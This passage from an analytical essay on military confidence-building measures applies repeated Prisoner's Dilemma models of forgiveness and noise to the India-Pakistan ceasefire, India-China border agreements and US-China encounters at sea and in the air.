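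Cooperation half the time is also a fairly optimistic figure. A formula in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015) implies that the share of cooperation between two tit-for-tat players depends only on the ratio of hostile-looking to friendly-looking errors. Military accidents mostly cause hostile-looking errors, because a lost drone looks like a violation, while few violations look like compliance unless nobody notices them. If hostile-looking errors are nine times as common, the pair ends up cooperating only a tenth of the time.

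### How much a state can forgive

Molander's remedy was to add some unconditional generosity to tit-for-tat. The generous version always rewards cooperation but lets a breach go unpunished with a fixed probability g. The other side can profit from breaches if g is too high.

A rival who breaches once and then goes back to complying earns 5 points instead of 3 for the breach, a gain of 2. On the next move the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − g, and the rival, who is now complying, then gets 0 instead of 3. The rival gains nothing overall if the expected loss, 3 × (1 − g), is at least 2, which requires g to be no more than one third.

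A rival who breaches on every move gets 5 points when the generous player forgives and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1 + 4g, where g is the rate of forgiveness. This exceeds the 3 points from honest cooperation only if g is more than one half. The stricter limit applies, so the best rate of forgiveness with these payoffs is one third. In general, the best rate is the smaller of (2R − S − T)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P), where T is the payoff from a one-sided breach, R is the payoff from mutual cooperation, P is the payoff from mutual defection and S is the victim's payoff.

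When two players each forgive a third of the other's breaches, an accidental breach leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. If each side breaches by mistake on one move in a hundred, they comply about 97% of the time, compared with half the time under strict tit-for-tat.

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reached the same figure in 1992 with a computer simulation. They had 100 strategies compete under constant errors, with successful strategies spreading and the rest shrinking. Near-constant defectors took over first. A strategy close to tit-for-tat then wore them down, and the strategy closest to forgiving one defection in three replaced it. The forgiving strategy spread only after the stricter one had reduced the defectors. This sequence may not carry over to a pair of states, because neither can die out.

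The best forgiveness rate of one third also depends on how the players interact. When Grim placed the same kind of players on a grid, where each met only its neighbours and copied the most successful of them, a rate of two thirds did best. Rival powers hardly resemble players on such a grid, but the gap between the two rates is a reason to rely on these models for the principle of forgiveness rather than for an exact figure.

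Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared forgiveness with contrition, in which a player who has breached by mistake accepts the retaliation without hitting back. They found that forgiveness works very well against players who have not adapted to noise, and that contrition restores cooperation even faster among players who have. The Soviet admiral who admitted his pilot's violation showed something close to contrition. Contrition only works if the offender knows of the offence.

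### Punishment when nobody cheated

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, explain why players may sometimes have to punish although they are sure that nobody cheated. They write about a cartel, a group of firms that agree to produce less so that prices stay high. No firm can see how much the others produce. Each sees only the market price, which falls if somebody cheats but also if demand happens to be weak. The firms therefore follow a rule:

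1. They agree on a trigger price.
2. While the market price stays above it, each firm produces only its agreed share.
3. When the price falls below it, all of them return to ordinary competition for a fixed time, whatever prices do meanwhile.
4. They then go back to the restricted output.

The rule works if the greater risk of setting off a price war exactly offsets the extra profit from slight overproduction. Every firm then keeps to its share, so weak demand, not cheating, sets off every price war. The firms know this but fight anyway, because cheating would become profitable if they trusted one another enough to let a low price pass.

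In a hypothetical case from Green and Porter, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week, and each price war lasts ten weeks. A price war then breaks out about once a year, and the firms spend a fifth of their time in one, even though the cartel is working as intended. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for an American rail freight cartel of the 1880s.

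Economists had usually taken such episodes as a sign that a cartel was breaking down. An outsider could make the same mistake about a CBM, since a government that suspends its compliance after an ambiguous incident may be trying to protect the agreement. Suspension is one step from withdrawal on the scale of erosion, but it may also lead back to compliance.

The comparison holds only if a suspension, like the cartel's price wars, ends on a date that everybody knows in advance. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) also supports brief punishment. In its simulations, players took turns and sometimes made mistakes. A strategy that answered a breach with a single breach and then tried to cooperate again did very well.

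Two armies also differ from the cartel's firms, which all see the same price. Each army has its own radar picture and may dispute that anything happened. A price war costs the firms money, but a government that suspends a hotline or a notification rule loses the explanations it will need for the next incident. It would do better to punish in some other way, as the American delegation did in 1980 when it declined Soviet hospitality in protest over Afghanistan but still attended the naval review.

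### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical agreement ends for good at the first unexplained incident that looks hostile. This is the harshest possible rule, and *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* notes that punitive strategies like this are highly sensitive to false signals of defection.

Each side has n encounters with the other in a month, so there are 2n in all. Each encounter has a chance e of looking hostile by accident. The side responsible explains a share q of these incidents convincingly. The chance that one encounter produces an unexplained incident is e(1 − q), and the chance that at least one encounter in the month does so is

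p = 1 − (1 − e(1 − q))^(2n).

The agreement lasts 1/p months on average. With e fixed at 5%:

| Encounters per side each month (n) | Share explained (q) | Chance of failure each month (p) | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 9.8% | about 10 months |
| 1 | 90% | 1.0% | about 100 months |
| 10 | 90% | 9.5% | about 10 months |
| 10 | 99% | 1.0% | about 100 months |

If the two sides can convincingly explain nine incidents in ten, the agreement lasts ten times as long as it would with no explanations. A tenfold increase in encounters cancels that gain, and the two sides would then have to explain 99 incidents in 100 to recover it. Rules that worked when patrols were rare can therefore fail when patrols become common, even if every crew is as careful as before.

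Individual agreements can last much longer or shorter than these averages. If the average duration is 10 months, half of the agreements would fail within seven months. If it is 100 months, about one in nine would still fail in the first year.

The annual review of the 1972 naval agreement is one way to raise q, because it gave each navy a regular occasion to explain itself. A hotline can allow explanations sooner, while both sides are still angry. The calculation also treats q as fixed, which is optimistic because governments tend to doubt each other's explanations when relations are bad. If q falls from 90% to 50% in the case with one encounter a month, the average duration drops from about 100 months to about 20.

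### The opposite danger

A state could also make the agreement last longer by tolerating more incidents. If the agreement ends only at the third unexplained incident, it lasts about 30 months instead of the 10 in the first row of the table. But a rival who knows the rule can commit two deliberate violations without ending the agreement.

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1960s book on military threats, Schelling explains how a rival exploits such tolerance. He compares the rival to a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades a little, and soon the parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Every promise to respond has a threshold below which nobody would act on it, since no country starts a war over a few drunken soldiers who wander across a line. A state that probes below that threshold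 and meets no resistance carries on and treats the trespass as a precedent. Small violations of a truce grow this way, though no single one seems worth a fight.

The common name for the method is salami tactics. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the name to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed in the late 1940s to have got his rivals to cut away their own party slice by slice.

Schelling suggests that a state which cannot define its limits exactly may benefit from a reputation for being "occasionally unreasonable", so that nobody can be sure which small violation will bring a response. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma supports this view, because predictable leniency is easier to exploit there than random leniency. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two breaches in a row, so a rival can breach on every other move without being punished. The rival then gets 5 and 3 points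 in turn, an average of 4. Against a player who forgives each breach with a probability of one third, the same rival averages exactly 3, which is what it would get by always cooperating.

Random retaliation is still uncomfortable for armed forces because it will sometimes punish genuine accidents. A state would prefer to know whether it is being probed, and frequent encounters help it find out. If a peaceful neighbour breaks the rules by accident in 5% of encounters, a probing neighbour might break them in 10% by adding deliberate violations. With one encounter a month, the prober would cause at most one incident a year about two-thirds of the time, which is unremarkable. With ten a month, the peaceful neighbour would cause about 6 incidents a year and the prober about 12, a total the peaceful neighbour would reach in fewer than one year in fifty. Frequent encounters wear out an intolerant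 agreement faster, but they also make probing easier to detect, provided that somebody keeps count.

### Why the same incident teaches opposite lessons

Officials rarely have such clean counts, and they often start with firm views about the other side. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, described two such views in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand and tests how much it can get away with, so a mild response invites another test. In the spiral model, both states mainly want security, but each sees its own precautions as defensive and the other's as threatening, so a firm response increases the hostility it was meant to stop.

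Almost any sequence of events fits both models:

| What follows an incident | Under the deterrence model | Under the spiral model |
|---|---|---|
| A firm response, then calm | Firmness stopped the probing | It was an accident and would not have recurred |
| A firm response, then more incidents | The response was too weak | The response provoked them |
| A mild response, then calm | The rival is waiting for a better moment | Restraint reassured the rival |
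| A mild response, then more incidents | Mildness invited them | Accidents recur, and restraint kept them small |

Jervis thought that the right model depends on what the adversary wants. In Molander's formula, the limit on forgiveness likewise depends on how much the rival gains from a one-sided breach. The limit is one third if a breach is worth 5 points to the rival. If it is worth only 2, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, the rival has no reason to cheat and a state can safely forgive every breach. If it is worth 5.5, the limit falls to one sixth, and at 6 it is zero. People who disagree about how to answer a stray ship may well agree about how reciprocity works and differ only on how much the other government would gain by cheating.

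Officials learn little about that gain from incidents. If one official thinks probing is 20% likely and another thinks it is 80% likely, both could still judge that a prober is twice as likely as a peaceful neighbour to cause an incident. After an incident, their estimates should rise to 33% and 89%, so they can still recommend opposite policies even though they reacted to the evidence in the same way. They would learn more from a concession that a prober would be unlikely to make, such as an early admission of fault, than from another ambiguous incident.

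### What the models leave out

Each player in these games is a single decision-maker with one set of payoffs. In a real government, the navy may value an agreement that the defence minister dislikes, and a local commander may cause an incident that nobody in the capital wanted. Domestic politics can also lower q, because a leader who fears losing face may reject an explanation that he privately believes. Schelling mentions that governments may also be tempted to describe a deliberate act as unauthorised, which makes honest explanations of this kind less credible.

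The models mostly isolate two players, whereas governments must also consider allies and other rivals who are watching. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* examines games in which a player's experience with one opponent affects its conduct towards another. As this crosstalk increases, or as each player has more neighbours, cooperative players must be less generous to resist a player who always defects. A state with several rivals may therefore have reason to treat each of them more harshly than it would treat a single rival.

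These models also keep payoffs the same indefinitely, although power shifts between states. Green and Porter assume an industry that is stable over time, and warn that their assumptions are quite restrictive. A state that is growing stronger may gain more each year from a one-sided breach, or expect better terms if it waits. Under Molander's formula, its rival can then safely forgive less. The agreement can fail even if accidents become no more frequent and both governments respond to them as they always have.

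## India's agreements with Pakistan and China, 1971–2026

India has confidence-building measures with two nuclear-armed neighbours, Pakistan and China, and frequent incidents have strained both sets. India and Pakistan face each other in Kashmir along the Line of Control, which they mapped together in 1972. In bad years their armies have fired across it thousands of times. India and China have never jointly mapped the Line of Actual Control, which separates their forces in the Himalayas. Neither army has reported a death from gunfire there since 1975, but twenty Indian soldiers died in a fight with sticks and rocks in June 2020.

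### A weekly call and a yearly list

After their war of December 1971, India and Pakistan set up a hotline between their directors general of military operations. Drawing on interviews with officers from both armies, Jacob (2017) found in *Ceasefire Violations in Jammu and Kashmir* that the two directors or their assistants spoke almost every Tuesday, and that either could ask for a call on another day. Four local hotlines along the Line of Control each carried fifty or sixty messages a month. Some replies came promptly and others took more than a day.

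The Indian and Pakistani generals use their hotline for routine matters, whereas leaders in Washington and Moscow kept theirs for crises. A fixed weekly call lets the generals explain a stray patrol without first deciding that the incident is serious enough to justify phoning.

An agreement of 31 December 1988 bars India and Pakistan from attacking each other's nuclear installations. They exchange lists of the sites it covers every 1 January, and the 2016 exchange was the twenty-fifth in a row, according to the Indian High Commission in Islamabad's *Exchange of list of Nuclear installations between India and Pakistan* (2016). Aviation & Defence Universe (2021) reported the thirtieth, which followed the worst year of firing since the 2003 ceasefire. The governments exchanged lists again in January 2026, less than eight months after they had fired missiles at each other. The duty takes little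 effort, falls on a fixed date and does not depend on how either side interprets an incident. The exchanges prove little about trust, because neither side can verify the other's list.

Two agreements of 6 April 1991 grew out of a more dangerous episode in the winter of 1986–87, when a very large Indian exercise near the border led Pakistan to move its own forces forward. The Los Angeles Times' *India, Pakistan to Cut Forces on Border* describes the settlement, under which both armies left one sector within 15 days, removed mines and closed temporary airfields. The first agreement requires advance notice of major exercises and troop movements. The second keeps combat aircraft ten kilometres from the other side's airspace. According to PA-X, a database of peace agreements, it allows unarmed transport aircraft and helicopters to fly as close as 1,000 metres and requires the two sides to contact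 each other by the quickest means in an emergency.

Neither agreement could stop a deliberate strike. In February 2019 Indian aircraft bombed a target inside Pakistan after a suicide attack in Kashmir, and Pakistani aircraft retaliated the next day. Both governments ignored the airspace rules when they wanted to send a message by force, then went back to following them.

The dates of later measures fit the rival claim that CBMs come after relations improve. *Important Agreements*, from the Indian High Commission in Islamabad, lists two measures dated 3 October 2005, when India and Pakistan were holding peace talks. One requires them to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, and the other sets up a communication link between their coast guards.

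### The ceasefire of 2003 and its violations

In November 2003 the two armies stopped firing along the Line of Control and the neighbouring stretch of border in Jammu, without signing a formal text. Pakistan later asked India to formalise the ceasefire, and Indian officials told Jacob they were reluctant because a formal agreement might prevent them from responding to militants who crossed the line.

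The table gives each government's count of violations by the other. Jacob collected the figures up to 2016. The later Indian figures come from the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Ceasefire Violations* (2019) and *Ceasefire Violation and Terrorist Attacks* (2021). The Pakistani figure for 2017 comes from Livemint's *The Troubling Rise of Indo-Pak Border Tensions* (2018). The one for 2020 comes from *Indian Charge d'affaires Summoned to register Pakistan's Strong Protest over Ceasefire Violations* (2020), by the Press Information Department of Pakistan.

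| Year | India's count of Pakistani violations | Pakistan's count of Indian violations |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 5,767 | – |
| 2003 | 2,841 | 11 |
| 2004 | 4 | 6 |
| 2005 | 6 | 9 |
| 2006 | 3 | 9 |
| 2007 | 21 | 18 |
| 2008 | 86 | 30 |
| 2009 | 35 | 46 |
| 2010 | 70 | 113 |
| 2011 | 62 | 104 |
| 2012 | 114 | 252 |
| 2013 | 347 | 464 |
| 2014 | 583 | 315 |
| 2015 | 405 | 248 |
| 2016 | 449 | 382 |
| 2017 | 971 | 1,299 (to late October) |
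| 2018 | 2,140 | – |
| 2019 | 3,479 | – |
| 2020 | 5,133 | 3,012 (to 23 December) |

The columns would differ even if both armies counted perfectly, because each government lists only what the other did. The columns also lack a common unit. In Jacob's account, one violation can mean thousands of shots and several exchanges of fire in different places over 24 hours, so a single night of firing could count as one violation or several. Local commanders decide what to report, and some benefit from exaggerating or downplaying an incident.

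Even Indian figures differ. Banerjee, a reporter for the Indian newspaper the Tribune, gives 4,645 ceasefire violations for 2020 on the Line of Control alone, whereas the home ministry's 5,133 includes the border in Jammu. Indian ministers gave parliament totals of 881 and 971 for 2017. The home ministry says 24 members of the security forces died in violations in 2020, while the defence minister's figure in the Daily Excelsior, a Jammu newspaper, was 46.

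The trend in firing is more reliable than the count for any one year. Jacob's separate counts from Indian and Pakistani newspapers miss many incidents, but they also show very little firing from 2004 to 2007 and much more after 2012. The two governments accuse each other of starting the firing, but they agree on roughly when the ceasefire held and when it weakened.

### Local quarrels and orders from above

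Jacob's figures fit poorly with India's usual explanation that Pakistani soldiers fire to cover militants crossing the line. India recorded more than 500 infiltration attempts a year from 2004 to 2007, when there was the least firing across the line, and only 121 in 2015, when it counted 405 violations.

Jacob attributes ceasefire violations mainly to disputes between the units that face each other. A 1949 agreement forbids new defences within 500 yards of the Line of Control, and the rules for the Jammu border set a limit of 150 yards. Both armies build inside these limits, often at night, and then argue about whether a taller bunker counts as a repair. They often judge the distance by eye. Jacob calls construction the most important cause of violations, but his evidence is mainly interviews, and his own data link only two major violations to it.

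The officers he interviewed also describe retaliating with very little forgiveness. A Pakistani general said that if one of his soldiers was hit, he had to try to kill at least one man on the other side. An Indian former director of military operations explained a 2013 raid by saying that the "balance sheet had to be maintained". But on 17 May 2016, when a burst of fire came from the Pakistani side without the red flare that should signal an accident, the Indian unit judged it accidental and did not fire back.

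Livemint's article disputes the emphasis on local causes because soldiers were using mortars, which they could hardly do without some political clearance. A retired Pakistani general told Jacob that leaders can halt an exchange within the hour. Both explanations can be true if local quarrels start the shooting and governments decide how much of it to tolerate. Jacob found that local factors mattered little while the governments were discussing their larger disputes.

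Unlike the American and Soviet navies, India and Pakistan had no regular procedure for settling what the ceasefire's rules meant, and some meetings that could have served this purpose lapsed. The heads of their border forces were supposed to meet twice a year, but in February 2021 India's home ministry told parliament that they had last met in November 2017.

The directors general continued their weekly Tuesday call. The defence minister said that India had used hotlines, local meetings and the weekly talks to protest about violations in 2020. India counted about a hundred violations a week that year, which the directors general had no authority to resolve.

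### The same hotline in 2018, 2021 and 2025

In May 2018 the two armies agreed over the hotline to respect the 2003 ceasefire fully. Firing fell for a while, but India counted more violations that year than in any year since 2003, and even more in 2019. On 25 February 2021 the armies made almost the same promise. The Indian Ministry of Defence's *Joint Statement* (2021) says the directors general had spoken over the hotline and agreed to observe the ceasefire strictly from midnight.

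India counted 380 violations in January 2021, 278 in February, and then only six in the months up to August, according to NDTV's *Only 6 Ceasefire Violations Since India-Pak Agreement In February*. In August 2023 a defence minister told parliament there had been only three since the recommitment and no shelling, according to Kashmir Observer's *24 Soldiers Died In Ceasefire Violations By Pakistan In 2020* (2023). The later total is lower than the earlier one, so the ministries were again counting differently, but by either figure the firing had almost stopped.

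Local quarrels alone cannot explain firing that ran at about twelve violations a day and then stopped overnight. Between 24 and 26 February 2021, the soldiers, bunkers and disputed ground stayed the same, but the soldiers' orders changed. The hotline and the promise were much the same in 2018 and 2021, so neither explains why only the 2021 promise held. One plausible reason is that by 2021 India had sent tens of thousands of troops to face China and wanted quiet on its front with Pakistan, while Pakistan was short of money.

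The renewed ceasefire ended in April 2025. Gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir on 22 April, and India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Pakistan then claimed the right to suspend all its bilateral agreements with India. Soldiers resumed firing across the line, and on 7 May India launched missiles at targets in Pakistan. India's director general, Rajiv Ghai, later said that he had tried to contact his Pakistani counterpart to explain the strikes but was turned away. The hotline was working, but an explanation was of no use to Pakistan because India had plainly intended the attack.

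Three days later, at 15:35 Indian time on 10 May, Pakistan's director general called his Indian counterpart. The two agreed to stop all firing on land, in the air and at sea from 17:00, according to a statement by India's foreign secretary printed in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. They arranged to speak again on 12 May. India complained of "very serious" violations soon after the deadline (VOV World, 2025), but the ceasefire took hold.

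The governments disagree about how much the hotline mattered. Indian officials said the military call ended the fighting without outside diplomacy, according to Business Today's *India, Pak agree to stop action on all fronts* (2025). MPR News' *India and Pakistan agree to a ceasefire in US-mediated talks* (2025) credits American mediation and mentions Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The accounts fit the two countries' positions, since India has long rejected outside involvement in their disputes and Pakistan has long sought it. Both could be largely right, if foreign governments persuaded the two sides to stop and the generals then set the time and told their forces. A ceasefire needs that second step, which was quick because officers had used the hotline nearly every week for decades.

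### India and China: the rules

India and China fought a war over their border in 1962. Between 1993 and 2013 they signed four main agreements on how their armies should behave while the boundary remained unsettled.

India and China began with force ceilings. The *Agreement on the Maintenance of Peace and Tranquility* (Stimson Center, 1993) required both sides to keep forces near the line to a minimum and reduce them to ceilings "to be mutually agreed". The 1996 agreement reaffirmed this aim, according to the Stimson Center (1998), but the governments never announced any numbers. They did make some local reductions. In November 1995, both sides dismantled guard posts that stood very close together in the Wangdong area (*India-China 1993*).

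The 1996 agreement between India and China bans gunfire and explosives within two kilometres of the Line of Actual Control. It also bars combat aircraft from flying within ten kilometres of the line without the other side's consent.

A 2005 protocol, reproduced in Outlook India's *Confidence Building Measures*, added details on exercises. The two armies should avoid exercises of more than about 15,000 troops close to the line. They must give 15 days' notice of any with more than about 5,000, stating the area, duration and units involved. They deliver the notice at a flag meeting between local commanders at the line. A side that suspects an air intrusion may ask for such a meeting within 48 hours, and the other side has up to four weeks to report its findings, which is fast enough for handling a complaint but too slow for an emergency.

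Under the 1993 agreement, soldiers who cross the line must pull back as soon as the other side cautions them. The 2005 protocol is more specific about a face-off, in which two groups of soldiers confront each other:

1. Both groups stop what they are doing and advance no further.
2. Both return to their bases at the same time.
3. Each informs its headquarters, and the two sides consult if necessary.
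4. Throughout, neither uses or threatens force, and neither puts up marks or signs on the spot.

In October 2013 India and China added rules for places where they had "no common understanding" of the Line of Actual Control. The text published in Indian Defence Review forbids soldiers to follow the other side's patrols there and lets either side ask the other to explain a doubtful activity. It also says they "may" consider a hotline between their military headquarters. The two armies have set up local hotlines, and the Indian army announced a sixth in August 2021, but the governments have announced no regular call like the one between India and Pakistan.

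### A line without a map

The rules on crossing the Line of Actual Control, firing near it and exercising beside it all depend on knowing where it runs. India puts its length at 3,488 kilometres, while Chinese officials have put it at about 2,000. The 1993 agreement required the two sides to check disputed segments together "when necessary", and the 1996 agreement committed them to exchange maps of the whole line as soon as possible. They exchanged maps of the middle sector, the least contentious, in 2000, but the process broke down in 2002 when they turned to the western sector. Prime Minister Narendra Modi asked to resume it in 2015, but Chinese officials replied that the earlier attempt had only caused complications.

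India and China each had a reason not to map the Line of Actual Control, because a map might weaken their territorial claims. The 1993 agreement therefore stated that references to the line did not prejudice either side's position on the boundary. That clause probably made the agreement possible, but it left the two sides without a shared definition of the line.

If India's version of the Line of Actual Control runs ten kilometres beyond China's, an Indian patrol and a Chinese patrol can meet in the strip between and each be on its own side according to its own map. Each may caution the other, but neither has a duty to pull back, so each government can report full compliance and accuse the other of a violation. The distance rules also fail there. A soldier in the middle of the strip is five kilometres from either version of the line, so the two-kilometre ban on firing, read literally, does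 not apply to him.

The 2005 procedure avoids part of this problem because it requires both groups to go back regardless of who was in the right. It works for patrols that meet by chance, but a side that builds a post inside the strip can say that its soldiers are already at their base. The lack of a map therefore favours the side that is quicker to build, and makes it hard to tell probing from an honest disagreement over the line.

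The Line of Control shows that a map would not have been enough to keep the peace. One Indian general told Jacob that its drafters had used a thick pen on a small-scale map, so the two armies can still disagree about individual positions. Even so, most officers said they generally knew where the line was, and they still fired across it.

### From Depsang to Galwan

In April 2013 Chinese soldiers pitched tents at Depsang, in the west, on ground India regarded as its own, and Indian soldiers camped opposite them. The face-off lasted three weeks, during negotiations on the agreement signed that October, according to *Border Defence Cooperation Agreement*. Both sides then withdrew without violence. The 2005 procedure had in effect worked, but three weeks late and only after talks between the governments.

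In 2017 Chinese soldiers began to extend a road on the Doklam plateau, which both China and Bhutan claim, and Indian soldiers crossed to stop them. India feared that the road would bring Chinese forces closer to the narrow corridor that connects its north-eastern states with the rest of the country. The troops faced each other for 73 days. A map of the undefined Line of Actual Control would not have prevented this, since the plateau lies outside that line and both sides had entered it for strategic reasons. In August Indian and Chinese soldiers also threw stones at each other beside Pangong lake, far to the west, which was a more serious breach of the rules on conduct than anything at Depsang.

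In the spring of 2020 China moved large forces towards the Line of Actual Control in Ladakh, and India sent reinforcements. Soldiers fought with fists and stones at Pangong on 5 May. Senior commanders met on 6 June and agreed to separate their forces gradually. On 15 June a fight broke out in the dark in the Galwan valley. India says its soldiers had gone to check whether the Chinese had removed a post, while China says they had crossed the line and attacked. Liu, in the South China Morning Post, reported 20 Indian soldiers dead and 76 injured. China later acknowledged four deaths of its own, which many Indian commentators consider too low.

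India maintained that the position of the Line of Actual Control at Galwan had never been in serious doubt, while China claimed the whole valley. Without an agreed map, outsiders could not check either version. If India is right, the missing map let China present a new claim as an old one, rather than causing an honest misunderstanding.

### Did the firearms ban limit the deaths?

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said that the soldiers at Galwan carried arms but did not fire them because of long-standing practice under the 1996 and 2005 agreements. Liu also traces the restraint to the 1996 agreement. Hundreds of men fighting at close quarters would almost certainly have killed more with rifles than they did with sticks. In 1967, when the two armies fought with machine guns and artillery at two passes in Sikkim, more than 80 Indian soldiers died, by India's count.

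It is harder to show that the 1996 ban on opening fire caused the restraint. The last reported deaths from gunfire before Galwan came in 1975, so the Indian and Chinese armies had already gone 21 years without any when they agreed to the ban. Both also knew that a shooting between nuclear powers could spread. The ban probably formalized an existing habit, and its main contribution may have been to give officers on each side a reason to expect the other side to hold fire too.

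After Galwan, India let its commanders use firearms in extraordinary circumstances, and on 7 September 2020 soldiers fired warning shots south of Pangong lake, the first shots on the line in 45 years. Each army blamed the other, and nobody died. In December 2022 soldiers fought again in the east, without guns. This is partial evidence that the habit of fighting without guns did not depend only on the text, since it survived a breach of the rule and a looser Indian policy.

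The ban may also have made brawls more likely. It does not cover clubs, and soldiers who could not shoot had come to treat a brawl as an acceptable way to contest ground. Firstpost, an Indian news site, points out that the same 1996 agreement forbids either side to use its forces to attack the other, so the deaths breached it regardless of the weapons used. The ban almost certainly kept the fight from becoming a battle, but the rules meant to prevent the fight had already failed, including the agreement the commanders had reached nine days earlier.

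### Buffer zones and scheduled patrols, 2020–2026

Between July 2020 and September 2022 the Indian and Chinese armies separated in stages at Galwan, Pangong, Gogra and Hot Springs. They created buffer zones, strips several kilometres wide that neither side patrols. The two countries have no agreed map of the line between them, but while a buffer zone lasts, any soldier inside it is in breach whichever version of the line is correct. Indian patrols and herders lost access to ground they had used before 2020. Indian critics argued that China had moved forward and then kept part of the gain by agreeing to move halfway back.

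Disengagement took longer at Depsang and Demchok. On 21 October 2024 India announced an arrangement for patrols to resume in both places, and by the end of the month the two armies had removed their forward camps. According to Indian press reports, the patrols are small and each side tells the other the dates in advance so that they do not meet. Both can then visit ground they both claim without conceding where the line is. In December Jaishankar told parliament that the earlier steps elsewhere were temporary and limited, and the buffer zones there remained in place.

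In August 2025 India and China agreed to set up an expert group to look for parts of the boundary they could settle early. As of 2026 they still have no agreed map of the Line of Actual Control, and both armies still keep large forces near it that were not there before 2020.

### How far each measure eroded

| Measure | Furthest stage reached | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan weekly hotline | None lasting | Pakistan turned away a call in May 2025 and used the hotline three days later |
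| Nuclear lists, 1988 | None | The governments exchanged lists every January |
| India–Pakistan airspace rules, 1991 | Partial compliance | Both sides crossed the limits in the crises of 2019 and 2025 |
| Meetings of border force chiefs | Non-use | They held none from November 2017 to at least February 2021 |
| Ceasefire of 2003 | Partial compliance, then collapse in 2025 | It recovered in 2021 and again after 10 May 2025 |
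| India–China force ceilings, 1993 and 1996 | Non-use | The governments never announced any numbers |
| Duty to respect the line, 1993 | Evasion | Each side applied its own version of the line |
| Firearms ban, 1996 | Partial compliance | Soldiers fired warning shots in 2020 |
| Face-off procedure, 2005 | Partial compliance | Soldiers stayed for weeks in 2013 and fought in 2020 |
| Headquarters hotline, 2013 | Non-use | The governments have announced no regular call |

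Neither India nor China suspended or withdrew from any of their agreements. After Galwan, each government still cited them to accuse the other, and India made respect for them one of its conditions for normal relations. Pakistan came closer in April 2025, when it claimed a right to suspend its agreements with India. However, it did not name the rules it would stop applying, and its general was using the hotline again within three weeks.

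## The United States and China at sea and in the air, 1998–2026

The United States and China, unlike India and China, share no border. Their forces meet at sea and in the air, mostly within a few hundred kilometres of the Chinese coast. American ships and aircraft go there to gather intelligence, to pass through the Taiwan Strait and to show that they regard these waters as open to everyone. Chinese forces follow or obstruct them. The two governments have written more rules for such encounters than the American and Soviet navies had in 1972, but they have had far more trouble keeping the accompanying talks going.

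### Talks first, rules later

In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It set up an annual meeting led by admirals or generals, working groups to prepare for it, and special meetings that either side could request after an incident. It contained no rules for captains or pilots. The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union had listed forbidden acts, which the two delegations could use to judge each year's incidents. For sixteen years the American and Chinese delegations had only the general international rules on collisions, and they disagreed about whether American forces should be operating near China at all.

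The American and Chinese presidents got a direct line in 1998, and the Pentagon and the Chinese defence ministry opened their own, the Defense Telephone Link, in 2008. The defence link carries voice and video, but a call takes place only if the other side agrees to it. Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that the few times Americans had used the hotline, it had "rung in an empty room for hours upon hours". Neither government has announced regular calls like the Tuesday one between the Indian and Pakistani generals, so each request for a call needs political approval.

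In April 2014, 21 navies from around the Pacific, including the American and Chinese, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea at a meeting in Qingdao. The code is voluntary. It gives captains radio phrases and signals in English for announcing what they are about to do. It also advises them to keep a safe distance and not to point guns, missiles or targeting radars at other ships. It advises pilots not to perform aerobatics or simulate attacks near ships. The code is for navies, so it does not cover coast guards or fishing boats.

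Two memoranda between Washington and Beijing followed in November 2014, when Obama visited Xi Jinping. They are political promises, not treaties.

Under the first memorandum, each side may notify the other of major changes in its defence policy and invite observers to its exercises. The memorandum sets no notification threshold comparable to the 25,000 troops of the Helsinki rule, so a state that gives no notice has not clearly broken it. A 2015 annex covers messages sent over the telephone link in a military crisis. Liang (2018), in *U.S., Chinese military officials meet for defense policy coordination talks*, reported that the working group on notices held its annual meeting in Beijing that winter. The Pentagon's account of its contacts with the Chinese military in 2024 does not mention the group, which suggests, but does not prove, that this measure has fallen out of use.

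The second memorandum sets rules of behaviour. Its 2014 annex covers encounters between ships and draws on the Qingdao code. An air annex, added in September 2015, tells pilots to keep a safe separation, avoid reckless manoeuvres, and refrain from rude gestures and language. It gives no minimum distance. At the 1998 agreement's annual session, delegations now review how both sides have applied these rules, as they did in Shanghai in November 2026, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

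### The collision of April 2001

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided off the island of Hainan with an American EP-3, a propeller aircraft that collects radio and radar signals. The fighter crashed and its pilot died. The EP-3 made an emergency landing at a military airfield on the island, and China held its 24 crew members for eleven days. Beijing said the American aircraft had turned into the fighter, while Washington said the Chinese pilot had flown too close and misjudged his approach.

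Donald Rumsfeld, the US Secretary of Defense, said after the collision that Chinese fighters had intercepted American reconnaissance flights 44 times in the preceding months, coming within about nine metres on six occasions and within three metres on two. The United States had protested in December 2000. The consultative agreement had been in force for almost three years, but it set no standard for when an approach was too close.

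American officials telephoned their Chinese counterparts in the first hours and could not get an answer. Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, later said it was sometimes hard to get the Chinese to pick up the phone when very difficult issues arose. Chinese leaders depended on reports from the commanders whose pilot had just died, and probably had not agreed on a position. Their officials may therefore have avoided calls because they did not yet know what their government thought, rather than to send a deliberate signal.

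The crew went home after the United States sent a letter saying it was very sorry for the pilot's death and for landing without verbal clearance. The 1998 agreement did not require the two governments to talk on the first day, and the special meeting it provided for took place on Guam in September, after diplomats had settled the main issues.

### The *Impeccable*, March 2009

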